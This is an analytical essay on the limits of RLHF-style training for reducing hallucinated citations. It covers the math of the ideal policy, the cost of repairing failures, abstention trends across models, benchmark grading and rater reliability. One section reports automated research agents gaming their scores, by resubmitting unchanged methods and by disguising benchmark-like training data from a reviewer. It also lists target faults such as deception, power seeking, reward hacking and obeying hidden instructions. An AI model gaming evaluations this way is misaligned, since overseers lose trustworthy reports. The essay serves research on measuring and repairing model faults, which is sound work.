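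Here $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$ is the ideal solution that Rafailov and colleagues start from. The term $\beta\log Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is never negative, so the best policy is $\pi^*$, where the divergence is zero.

Now divide the answers into failures and acceptable answers. Suppose the starting model fails with probability $p$, and that every acceptable answer scores $\Delta$ points higher than every failure. After ideal training, the failure probability is

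$$p' = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}$$

With $p$ at 10 per cent, a gap of 2 and $\beta = 0.5$, the exponential is about 55 and $p'$ is about 0.2 per cent. The model now fails about 2,000 times in a million such queries, down from 100,000. The improvement is large but easy to overestimate, because a retest of 300 runs would show no failures more than half the time.

To bring the rate down to one in a million at the same $\beta$, the reward model would have to score good answers 5.8 points higher than bad ones, and no finite gap would bring the rate to zero. The developer could instead lower $\beta$ to about 0.17, but a weaker penalty makes it easier for the policy to exploit the reward model's mistakes.

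If the reward model scores an invented legal reference as highly as an honest reply, the exponential equals one and a 10 per cent failure rate on legal questions stays at 10 per cent, however well the repair worked on medical ones. Actual training only approximates this ideal solution and adjusts parameters that all prompts share, so the legal failure rate may rise or fall, but the reward does not favour the honest reply.

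Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, use the term support-preserving alignment for methods that make bad outputs rarer without making them impossible. They also put filters around a range of current models and measured how often harmful answers got through. The rate fell as the filters made more queries, then levelled off above zero for every model. This is limited evidence because they identified harm by keywords, which can flag harmless text and so could create a floor of their own, and because they varied the amount of filtering rather than the amount of feedback. But the experiment isn't needed to show that support-preserving methods can't eliminate bad outputs, since multiplying a positive probability by a positive factor never gives zero.

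This training suppresses a failure without removing it, as critics say, but most users would never see a failure that occurs at a rate of one in a billion. The number of different failures that need repair matters more to a developer.

### How many repairs a developer would need

Failures differ in how often they occur. Suppose there are 100,000 types, and that their frequencies are proportional to 1/rank, so that the second most common type occurs half as often as the most common one and the hundredth a hundredth as often. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow this pattern, which linguists call Zipf's law. Repairing the $m$ most common of $N$ types then covers the share

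$$\frac{H_m}{H_N}, \qquad H_n = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n}$$

of all failures. The costs below assume 1,000 comparisons for each repair, at ten minutes each and 40 dollars an hour.

| Types repaired | Share of failures covered | Labelling cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24 per cent | 67,000 dollars |
| 100 | 43 per cent | 670,000 dollars |
| 1,000 | 62 per cent | 6.7 million dollars |
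| 10,000 | 81 per cent | 67 million dollars |

Every tenfold increase in spending covers another 19 per cent of the original failures. This is the critics' most precise argument, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is about how failures are distributed across types. If a type's frequency were inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the top hundred types would account for more than 99 per cent of failures, and a developer could stop there. The second is that repairing one type of failure doesn't affect the others.

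In *The Architecture of Errors*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026) argue that the number of repairs a model needs depends mainly on how much it has to handle. They distinguish an open domain, where users might bring any task, from what they call a patch, such as reviewing contracts under one country's law with a fixed set of documents, tools and acceptance rules.

Arbuzov and colleagues prove that no finite set of repairs covers every kind of failure in the open domain. The proof assumes an endless sequence of failures in which any finite set of repairs that handles all the earlier failures misses the next one. A finite set that handled every failure would therefore have to miss one, which is a contradiction. The logic is sound, but the result depends almost entirely on the assumption that open-ended use produces such a sequence. The result also concerns the worst case. Arbuzov and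 colleagues note that the uncovered failures may be endless in kind and still make up a tiny share of what users encounter.

Within a patch, they assume that the list of failure types is finite and that the number of types found grows with the logarithm of the number of failures examined. They call the second assumption an empirical postulate. It implies that common types turn up early and rare ones take many more failures to find. If it holds with the constant they use for planning, finding five more types takes roughly 15 times as many observed failures, and ten more takes about 220 times as many.

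They then assume that the top $m$ of $|C|$ types account for a share $\ln m/\ln|C|$ of the errors, which gives the number of repairs sufficient to bring the error rate at each difficult decision from $e$ down to $\varepsilon$:

$$m \ge |C|^{\,1-\varepsilon/e}$$

With 17 types of failure on the list, ten repairs cut the failure rate to a fifth. That is far more encouraging than the table, which assumed 100,000 types.

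Arbuzov and colleagues take the figure of 17 from ErrorAtlas, a survey of mistakes by 83 models on 35 datasets. They also cite a study of code written by 14 models, in which two error types made up 86 per cent of the failures. But the larger type, at 64 per cent, was AssertionError, which on that benchmark means that the program ran and failed a test of its result. Programs can return a wrong result for thousands of reasons, and no single round of feedback would remove them all. Similarly, "hallucination" could be one of the 17 entries and cover every invented reference in medicine, law and history. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that such categories are a noisy stand-in for the underlying faults, and that nobody has measured how noisy.

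Most of the repairs in their evidence are also tools. Letting models do arithmetic by writing and running Python code raised accuracy on one set of hard word problems from 20 to 62 per cent. Software that blocks any token violating a required format eliminates format errors, which reweighting can't do. A developer whose model fails at sums or produces broken tables should probably try such tools before paying for comparisons. Each tool tends to remove only one class of error. For example, feedback from running the code helped models fix syntax errors but not logic errors.

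A low error rate per decision may also not be enough. An answer that involves 50 difficult decisions, each with a 1 per cent chance of error, is error-free only about 60 per cent of the time. Arbuzov and colleagues say that setting a target for whole answers, rather than for each decision, brings the number of repairs needed closer to the full list of failures.

Nobody has yet published a plot of the number of failure types found against the number of failures examined for a single deployment. A developer with a log of complaints can make one by sorting the failures by arrival time and counting the new types in each successive thousand. If the count drops quickly, a limited series of repairs may be enough. If it stays the same, the developer is closer to the situation in the table.

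### What carries over to prompts nobody labelled

Both calculations treat repairs as separate, but training changes parameters that every answer depends on, so repairing one failure can fix others. Ouyang and colleagues saw this with InstructGPT. Over 96 per cent of their training data was in English and very little of it concerned code, yet the model followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about programs, though it sometimes replied in English to questions in other languages. Their evidence was examples rather than measured rates, but these abilities are hard to explain if training taught the model only the cases that labellers saw.

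Training a model to follow instructions may generalize more easily than correcting its factual errors. The base model was already trained on text in many languages, and further training can bring out one general habit of following instructions. But to admit that it doesn't have a study on naps to cite, the model must detect, for each topic, whether it can recall a real source.

Evidence also suggests that some of the change is shallow. In 2024 Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base models. The two differed most in the first few tokens of an answer, where a refusal normally begins, and much less afterwards. Once an answer had a harmful opening, the trained model tended to continue much as the base model would have. Training on examples in which the answer starts badly and then recovers made the change reach further into the text and made the models harder to misuse,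 so developers can partly correct the shallowness by changing the training data. The study concerned refusals of harmful requests, and invented references may behave differently. Still, a developer who retests a repaired model should read whole answers, because an invented citation can follow an accurate opening.

### Ten failures repaired by automated researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report the fullest recent test of repairing faults one by one. They used AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, a model made by Anthropic, where Kirchner works and Chen held a fellowship. The agents tried to reduce ten faults in small open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, concealing uncertainty, social bias, privacy violations, power seeking, reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure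 of success), complying with disguised harmful requests, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. They defined hallucination as making claims that a supplied source does not support, so the invented nap study would not have counted.

For each fault, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each cycle, an agent proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. It then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and posted the score for the others. The rules barred agents from using test questions or copying answers from a stronger model. The agents had no labellers. About three quarters of the methods trained the target model on its own outputs, sorted or rewritten by rule.

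Three to five benchmarks supplied the score for each fault. Chen and colleagues calculated what share of the distance to a perfect result each method had closed:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A model that rises from 60 to 80 per cent has closed half the gap to 100 per cent. The benchmark results were combined by their geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement, so an agent could not win by improving on only one test.

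This is the series of retests from the start of the section, done far more thoroughly than in the GPT-3 cases. Each fault had a further benchmark that the agents never saw, drawn from a different dataset or from new scenarios. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on this benchmark for all ten faults. Chen and colleagues also used Petri, a tool in which another model improvises conversations to provoke the fault, and the repaired models did better on almost every fault and conversation length. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. But when agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. A developer who measures a repair with one set of similar prompts is likely to have the same problem.

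The complete system closed only 23 per cent of the gap in one set of runs on sycophancy and 29 per cent in another.

Chen and colleagues report the side effects in an appendix. They rejected any method that clearly lowered scores for general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. General knowledge held steady or improved in eight of the ten repaired models. Mathematics fell by 10 points in the model repaired for reward hacking and by 5 in the one repaired for social bias. Instruction-following fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in half of them. Each of these drops was within the margin of error, and the check could miss a loss of up to about 11 to 13 points. But instruction-following is unlikely to have fallen in all ten by chance, even though the repairs started from only five different models. Mixing in pretraining updates, as Ouyang and colleagues did, might limit this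 loss too.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers, each with at least a year's experience in AI safety and a paper on one of these faults, to propose methods. The researchers had up to eight hours and covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method scored higher on all seven, overtaking the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues note that the comparison favours the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing scores and the researchers could not. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. The difference in price is less doubtful. An agent cost about 4 dollars an hour to run, so five agents running for 48 hours cost under 1,000 dollars, plus the hire of the chips. The human researchers were paid 150 dollars an hour.

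A monitor found 39 cases of cheating in 1,601 attempts. In most, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others, an agent built training data to resemble a benchmark and disguised this from the reviewer. None of the cases became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

They also ran a trial closer to commercial practice. A weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, chose training data to repair all ten faults at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65 per cent on the Petri audit, against 72 per cent for the released model. It used about 2,400 examples, far fewer than Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Llama 2's data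 covered everything Meta wanted from a chatbot rather than ten measured faults, and the early version of Opus had already had some related training.

When a developer knows the fault and has several good tests for it, these results considerably weaken the critics' claim about cost. The expensive part becomes building the tests, which people still chose and checked by hand. The results provide less evidence about durability, since nobody tested whether the repairs survive extensive further training on other tasks.

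They also don't extend to faults that are hard to measure. Bowkis and colleagues, in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), argue that much AI safety research involves vague tasks that people struggle to check. Automated research on those tasks could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice, leaving developers confident in an unsafe model. Chen and colleagues agree, and for that reason chose faults with public benchmarks, which provide the score their agents need as a target.

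## Checking whether wrong answers fall or change form

A model's benchmark score can improve while the model becomes less reliable. Every response to a factual question is right, wrong or an abstention, and most benchmarks report only the share that is right. If that share rises by ten points, the model may be giving fewer wrong answers, or it may be abstaining less and giving more wrong answers as well as more right ones.

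Suppose the developer whose model invents citations asks it for a source on 1,000 questions, before and after a repair.

| 1,000 questions (illustration) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 400 | 550 |
| Wrong | 250 | 400 |
| Declined | 350 | 50 |
| Right, as a share of questions attempted | 62 per cent | 58 per cent |
| Wrong, as a share of questions it didn't get right | 42 per cent | 89 per cent |

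Accuracy has risen from 40 to 55 per cent, but users now get 400 bad references instead of 250. Comparing the model's old and new answers to each question would show where the new errors came from. For example, the model might get 80 right and 230 wrong of the 310 questions it used to decline and now answers. The quickest way to spot such a change is to check the last row of the table, which shows what the model does when it doesn't have the right answer.

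### Thirty-two models on the same questions

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, made these counts for 32 models released between 2020 and 2023. Ten belonged to OpenAI's GPT family, ten to Meta's LLaMA family and twelve to the BLOOM family from BigScience, an open research project. Some models had only been pretrained. Developers had trained the others further to follow instructions, often with human feedback.

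The models were asked to add numbers of up to 100 digits, unscramble anagrams, name the largest city within a given distance of another, answer multiple-choice science questions, and do clerical jobs such as rescheduling an agenda. Each model got every question in 15 wordings, which produced about 4.2 million responses. Zhou and colleagues used simple rules to sort these into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Avoidant responses included refusals, hedges and any other text that didn't answer the question.

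Zhou and colleagues also wanted to know whether models fail where people would expect them to. Participants, mostly non-experts, estimated how likely people were to fail at various questions. The researchers then looked for a countable feature that correlated with these estimates, such as the number of letters in an anagram or the number of carried digits in a sum. The resulting scale gives the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, and adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35.

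Difficulty concordance measures how well a model's successes follow this scale. It is perfect if the model gets everything right up to some level of difficulty and everything wrong above it, because a user could then learn where to stop relying on the model. For avoidance, Zhou and colleagues tracked how often each model declined and whether it declined more as questions got harder. Stability across prompts is the chance that a result survives a change of wording:

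$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big[P(\text{right under } p' \mid \text{right under } p) + P(\text{not right under } p' \mid \text{not right under } p)\Big]$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are two wordings of the same question. The value is 1 if wording never affects the result, and 0.5 if the result under one wording doesn't help predict the result under another.

The further-trained models were right more often than the raw ones, and their results were more stable. They were also wrong more often, because they had largely stopped abstaining. Abstention dropped steeply between the smallest GPT-3 and text-davinci-003, a 2022 model OpenAI trained with RLHF. It rose slightly in GPT-3.5-turbo and almost disappeared in GPT-4. The remaining abstentions were not concentrated on the hardest questions, where they would have been most useful.

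Difficulty concordance, the degree to which a model's errors fall on the questions people find hard, was worse in the further-trained models. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. It was almost perfect on science questions up to medium difficulty, but Zhou and colleagues found no other range of questions where errors were so rare. No LLaMA model answered 60 per cent of questions correctly at the easiest level. A user who saw one of these models solve a hard problem therefore couldn't assume that it would solve an easy one.

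In a second study, participants judged whether a model's output was correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake is to accept a wrong answer as right. Zhou and colleagues plotted how often this happened by task and difficulty instead of giving one overall rate. The rate was low only for easy sums and for a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to check. According to Futurism, participants misjudged answers between 10 and 40 per cent of the time, a range that would also include right answers they rejected. They could tell that a question was hard and still accept a wrong answer to it. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes the same weakness in current use and warns that people might stop checking altogether once models are right often enough.

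### How much of this human feedback explains

Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, OpenAI changed both the size of the model and its further training, so the trend across that family can't show which change caused wrong answers to replace abstentions. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared nine pairs of models, each with a raw model and a further-trained version that had the same pretraining. The further-trained versions again abstained less and gave more wrong answers.

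However, six of the nine pairs are BLOOM models, which BigScience trained further on examples of many tasks, without preference comparisons or a reward model. Only the three Llama 2 pairs used RLHF, and Meta combined it with supervised fine-tuning and safety training. The shift was also smaller in the LLaMA family than in GPT. Since BLOOM changed in the same direction without RLHF, learning to respond in the form of an answer may be enough to turn abstentions into errors.

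Many of the lost abstentions were also of little use. Raw models often produced text that nobody could interpret as an answer, and the study counted it as avoidance. Users lose nothing when a model stops rambling, though a confident wrong answer can do more harm than rambling does. In the further-trained models, more of the remaining abstentions were real admissions of not knowing. Zhou and colleagues describe this trend as positive but inconsistent.

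The prompts didn't encourage abstention either. The examples printed in the paper don't mention that the model may decline to answer, and those for the clerical tasks instruct it to output only what was requested. A model that followed that instruction exactly couldn't express doubt. The study therefore measures what models did by default, and they might have abstained more if the prompts had offered that option.

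In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), outside experts mostly praised the study but pointed out its age. Nature received it in June 2023 and published it 15 months later, just after OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Pablo Haya Coll, a computational linguist in Madrid, tried the paper's example prompts on o1-preview and saw a significant improvement on problems that GPT-4 had failed. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, of the Open University of Catalonia, doubted that many people use language models for anagrams or long sums.

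Zhou and colleagues replied with a collection of failures from newer models. For example, o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". The o1 models also sometimes spent 140 seconds or more on very hard questions and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that these are selected anecdotes. They show that the fault still existed in late 2024, but not how common it was.

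### Separating the stages of training

Ouyang and colleagues compared raw GPT-3 with the finished InstructGPT, so their figures for made-up information combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The figures in OpenAI's January 2022 announcement come closer to isolating the effect of human feedback because they are separate for each stage, although they are combined across model sizes.

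| OpenAI's 2022 figures | GPT-3 | After supervised fine-tuning | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information on customers' tasks | 41 per cent | 8 per cent | 17 per cent |
| Truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA | 22 per cent | 21 per cent | 41 per cent |

Learning from example answers accounts for the whole fall in made-up information, and the rate then doubled during RLHF. On TruthfulQA, however, RLHF produced the improvement. Ouyang and colleagues found an equally large gain when they left out the questions that had been chosen because GPT-3 answered them wrongly.

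OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) also describes a large improvement on TruthfulQA after RLHF. GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's internal factuality tests, but feedback doesn't account for the whole gain, because GPT-4 was already a more capable model before RLHF. On multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4 did equally well on average before and after RLHF, so OpenAI concluded that its exam ability came mainly from pretraining.

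GPT-4's calibration got worse, however. On a multiple-choice test, the average gap between the probability it gave an answer and the rate of correct answers grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points. The formula for the ideal policy shows how calibration can worsen without a change in accuracy. Suppose the model gives one of two options a probability of 60 per cent, and such answers are right 60 per cent of the time. If the reward model scores that option one point higher than the other and $\beta$ is 0.5, the odds rise from 1.5 to about 11, and the probability to 92 per cent. The model still picks the same option, so it is still right only 60 per cent of the time. OpenAI hasn't published enough about GPT-4's training to show whether this was the cause.

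Truthfulness doesn't always improve. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) followed several models through alignment training and tested them on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, where accuracy fell by 25 per cent on average. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the fall, and neither of the two preference-training methods offset it. Choosing an answer from a list is a different task from writing one, which may partly explain why these results differ from OpenAI's.

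The best-supported effects of RLHF itself in these early models are therefore higher TruthfulQA scores in OpenAI's models and worse calibration in GPT-4. InstructGPT's lower rate of made-up information should not be attributed to RLHF, and nobody has shown that RLHF was the main reason models stopped abstaining. A developer can find out which training stage caused a change in its own model by saving a copy after each stage and testing every copy on the same questions.

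### Why a base model invents facts

TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions. Pretraining text usually contains both the misconception and its correction, so feedback can teach a model to prefer the correction. Errors in obscure citations are harder to fix because the model may never have seen the right answer.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining leads models to fill such gaps. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. When the researchers asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates.

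Their argument starts from the idea that writing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one. Imagine a test that mixes true statements with random false ones in equal numbers. The model's own probabilities can serve as the judge, with any statement above a certain threshold counting as true. For a base model without prompts, Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

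Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the model's error rate on the sorting test (the letters stand for "is it valid"). $|\mathcal{V}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the threshold. If the model can't tell true from false at all, it gets half of the test wrong, so the first term equals one.

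For birthdays, the two terms that follow are small. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so false statements far outnumber valid ones. Pretraining also tends to keep $\delta$ small, because rescaling model probabilities that were consistently too high or too low would reduce the training loss.

A birthday follows no pattern, so a model can learn it only from training data that includes it. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. They use a method of Alan Turing's, in which the share of facts that appear only once is a good estimate of how often the next question will concern a fact missing from that data. The full theorem subtracts small corrections, which lower the 20 per cent to about 18 per cent for a well-calibrated model with 100 million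 training examples and 364 wrong dates per person.

The model could avoid these errors by saying that it doesn't know, but pretraining teaches it to imitate its training text. People who write about someone's birthday usually state a date, so the model will too, even for a person who doesn't appear in that text. Much the same applies to an article on naps that only one or two web pages mention.

Other errors occur because the model is bad at the task. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten separate trials it answered either two or three. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Using a better model fixed this error, whereas teaching DeepSeek-V3 to abstain would only have hidden its inability to count the letters.

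Some researchers consider hallucination unavoidable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of it on every possible input. They define a hallucination as any mismatch between the model's output and the true answer, so even "I don't know" seems to count as one. Kalai and colleagues reply with a counterexample, a program that combines a fixed database of answers with a calculator and says "I don't know" to everything else. It never states a falsehood, though few people would want to use it. Both results can be true because only the proof requires an answer to every question.

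To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some internal signal of uncertainty, and models seem to have one. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and can assess their own answers. Feedback that teaches a model to act on this signal could therefore reduce invented citations in subjects that no labeller covered.

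### Grading that rewards a guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination survives further training largely because of how developers grade their models. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. The exception was WildBench, where a model grades answers against a rubric, and even there "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

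They propose telling the model in the prompt to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$, and charging $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. An abstention scores zero. For a threshold of 75 per cent the formula gives a penalty of 3 points, although the paper prints 2.

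| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.2 | −0.6 | −2.2 | −7.0 |
| 50 per cent | 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | −4.0 |
| 80 per cent | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95 per cent | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A model that is 20 per cent sure of a citation should offer it under ordinary grading, which doesn't penalise errors, because the guess earns 0.2 points on average. If the grader deducts 3 points for an error, the same guess loses 2.2 points on average, and the model scores better by abstaining. The right penalty depends on the use, since an invented reference does more damage in a legal filing than in a list of ideas for further reading.

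*Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's own summary of this research, shows how much is missed when models are judged on accuracy alone. It compares two small models on SimpleQA, OpenAI's 2024 set of short factual questions, with answers graded as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

| SimpleQA | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Wrong | 75 per cent | 26 per cent |
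| Declined | 1 per cent | 52 per cent |
| Right, as a share of questions attempted | 24 per cent | 46 per cent |
| Average score with a penalty of 3 | −2.0 | −0.6 |

The older model, o4-mini, is two points more accurate but makes almost three times as many errors. If the two models have roughly the same knowledge, the newer one's abstentions lost it about two right answers per hundred questions and prevented 49 wrong ones. Abstaining at random would have lost far more right answers, so the newer model must have abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. Even so, under a penalty of 3, it would have scored better by declining every question.

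The comparison supports the claim that accuracy scores can favour guessing. It also suggests that a developer can build a more cautious model without waiting for benchmarks to change, since OpenAI did so while right-or-wrong grading was still the norm. Kalai and colleagues argue from incentives and didn't test experimentally whether changing the benchmarks would change the models.

RLHF doesn't have to reward guessing as these benchmarks do, because labellers can prefer an honest "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* lists RLHF and DPO among the methods that have reduced hallucinations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), however, argues that labellers often prefer confident answers and that reward models learn the same preference.

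### Needless refusals

A fix that penalises errors can also make a model decline questions it could have answered. To measure this, the developer has to count abstentions separately for answerable and unanswerable questions.

Suppose a test has 700 answerable questions and 300 unanswerable ones. Two repaired models each decline 270 of the unanswerable questions, but the first also declines 35 of the answerable ones and the second declines 280. Both invent answers to the remaining 30 unanswerable questions, so they would score the same on a count of invented answers, even though the first attempts 665 answerable questions and the second only 420.

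In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), instructing GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to abstain when they lacked evidence eliminated their hallucinations on a 50-question test without any training. However, the models also declined 10 per cent of the answerable questions, which could be five questions or fewer. A developer should try such an instruction before paying people to compare answers, because it costs almost nothing.

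*PhantomBench* (2026) tested whether models answer that an invented concept doesn't exist. Gemma 3 hallucinated in 73 per cent of its answers, Mistral in 34 per cent, Qwen 2.5 in 9 per cent and the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in 7 per cent. But models that abstained more often on invented concepts also tended to abstain more often on real ones. Part of the difference in hallucination rates may therefore come from a general tendency to abstain rather than a better ability to tell real concepts from fake ones.

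The wording of the question also mattered. The models hallucinated 33 per cent of the time when asked what an invented concept meant, but only 16 per cent when asked whether it existed. They often had the information they needed to decline but didn't use it when the question implied that the concept was real. A user who asks for "the study showing that naps improve memory" similarly assumes that the study exists. Developers could train the model to check whether a source exists before describing it, which would reduce errors without making the model more cautious about everything.

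### Error and abstention rates in recent models

*AA-Omniscience*, a test of factual knowledge across many subjects, subtracts points for wrong answers but not for abstentions. At its launch in November 2025, only three leading models scored above zero. GPT-5 at its "high" setting and Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39 per cent, but had hallucination rates of 81 and 64 per cent respectively.

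These rates are shares of the questions that the model failed to get right, like the last row of the first table in this section. They can't be shares of all answers, because GPT-5's 39 per cent accuracy and 81 per cent rate of wrong answers would add up to more than 100. GPT-5 missed 61 per cent of the questions and gave wrong answers to 81 per cent of those, so about 49 per cent of all its responses were wrong. Grok 4 had the same accuracy, but about 39 per cent of its responses were wrong, ten points fewer. The other responses that weren't correct, 12 per cent for GPT-5 and 22 per cent for Grok 4, were abstentions or partial answers.

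Some models with less knowledge were better at recognising what they didn't know. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, had lower accuracy but also a low hallucination rate. *AA-Omniscience* recommends such models for systems that can look things up, because a model that recognises a gap in its knowledge can pass the question to a search tool. OpenAI makes a similar point about small models. When asked a question in Māori, a model that knows none of the language can say so, but one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

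Other current tests differ in how they treat a guess. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) is a set of 1,000 questions based on SimpleQA, with wrong reference answers corrected. Its main score, F1, combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions attempted:

$$F_1 = \frac{2c}{2-a}$$

where $c$ is the share of right answers and $a$ the share of abstentions. On OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, gpt-5-thinking-mini would score 0.30 and o4-mini 0.24, so this measure puts the more cautious model ahead. It still rewards some guessing, because an extra guess raises the score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. For gpt-5-thinking-mini, that means any guess with a better than 15 per cent chance.

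Error rates on these tests are also much higher than a typical user would see. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), for example, bases one of its four tests on topics that interest many users, but keeps only the questions that are still difficult for models. The models must answer them from memory, without searching the web. The results are useful for comparing models but of little use for estimating how many of a customer's own questions a model will get wrong.

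Abstention rates still varied widely in the spring of 2026. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested whether five models would recommend nonexistent software packages when writing code, an error much like inventing a citation. In runs from late April, GPT-5.4-mini refused 32 per cent of the requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 19 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Pro refused 8 per cent, and DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each refused 2 per cent or less. These rates don't show how many refused requests the model could have answered safely, so the lowest rate isn't necessarily the best.

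None of these comparisons can show what human feedback contributed, because the models differ in pretraining, in the automatic checks and AI judgements used to train them, and in how much they reason before answering. The AA-Omniscience results are almost a year old, and developers have released newer models since. A developer choosing between two current models would learn more by running a few hundred of its own customers' questions through both and counting the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

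## When the people giving feedback reward the wrong answer

A developer can count wrong answers only if someone recognises them, and RLHF depends on the same ability. Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that RLHF assumes that raters recognise good answers and that reward models accurately represent the raters' preferences.

A rater who doesn't look up a cited article can still see how long each reply is, how confident and polite it sounds, and whether it agrees with the user, so she chooses based on those features. The reward model learns to score them highly, and training makes the policy produce more of them, including in factually wrong answers.

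### A rater who catches six errors in ten

Suppose a labeller compares a confident reply containing an invented reference with an honest reply that admits to knowing no study. She notices the invention 60 per cent of the time and picks the honest reply, and the rest of the time she picks the confident one. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the reward model therefore scores the honest reply higher by $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41 points.

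This preference is correct but weak. With $\beta = 0.5$, ideal training multiplies the odds of the honest reply by 2.25. The starting model in the earlier example wrote the invented reply 30 times as often as the honest one, and after this training it would still write the invented reply 13 times as often.

The calculation also assumes that the reward model can tell an invented reference from a real one. Suppose it can't, and that half of the confident replies in the data cite real articles. The labeller always prefers those to "I know of no study", as she should. If $d$ is the share of inventions she notices and $f$ the share of confident replies that contain one, confident replies win

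$$1 - f\,d$$

of all comparisons. With $f$ at one half and $d$ at 60 per cent, they win 70 per cent. The reward model has to give real and invented references the same score, so it puts both 0.85 points above the honest reply. Training now multiplies the odds of the invention by 5.4.

| Inventions the rater notices | Honest reply beats an invented reference | Confident replies win overall |
|---|---|---|
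| 40 per cent | 40 per cent | 80 per cent |
| 60 per cent | 60 per cent | 70 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 80 per cent | 60 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 100 per cent | 50 per cent |

In the last row, this reward model scores confident and honest answers equally, even with a perfect rater. Better raters help only to the extent that the reward model can detect the differences they notice. A developer could give the reward model the information it lacks, for example by attaching the result of a database search to each answer it scores.

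Hiring more raters per item may improve the feedback only slightly, and can make it worse. If three raters each independently notice 60 per cent of made-up claims, their majority vote goes to the honest reply 65 per cent of the time. If each notices only 40 per cent, the majority vote goes to the honest reply 35 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for a single rater.

### How far raters agree with each other and with experts

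InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other on about 73 per cent of comparisons, where random choices would give 50. If each labeller independently had the same chance of picking the better answer, that chance would be about 84 per cent. But raters who share a weakness for confident prose will also agree on wrong answers, which would make this estimate too high.

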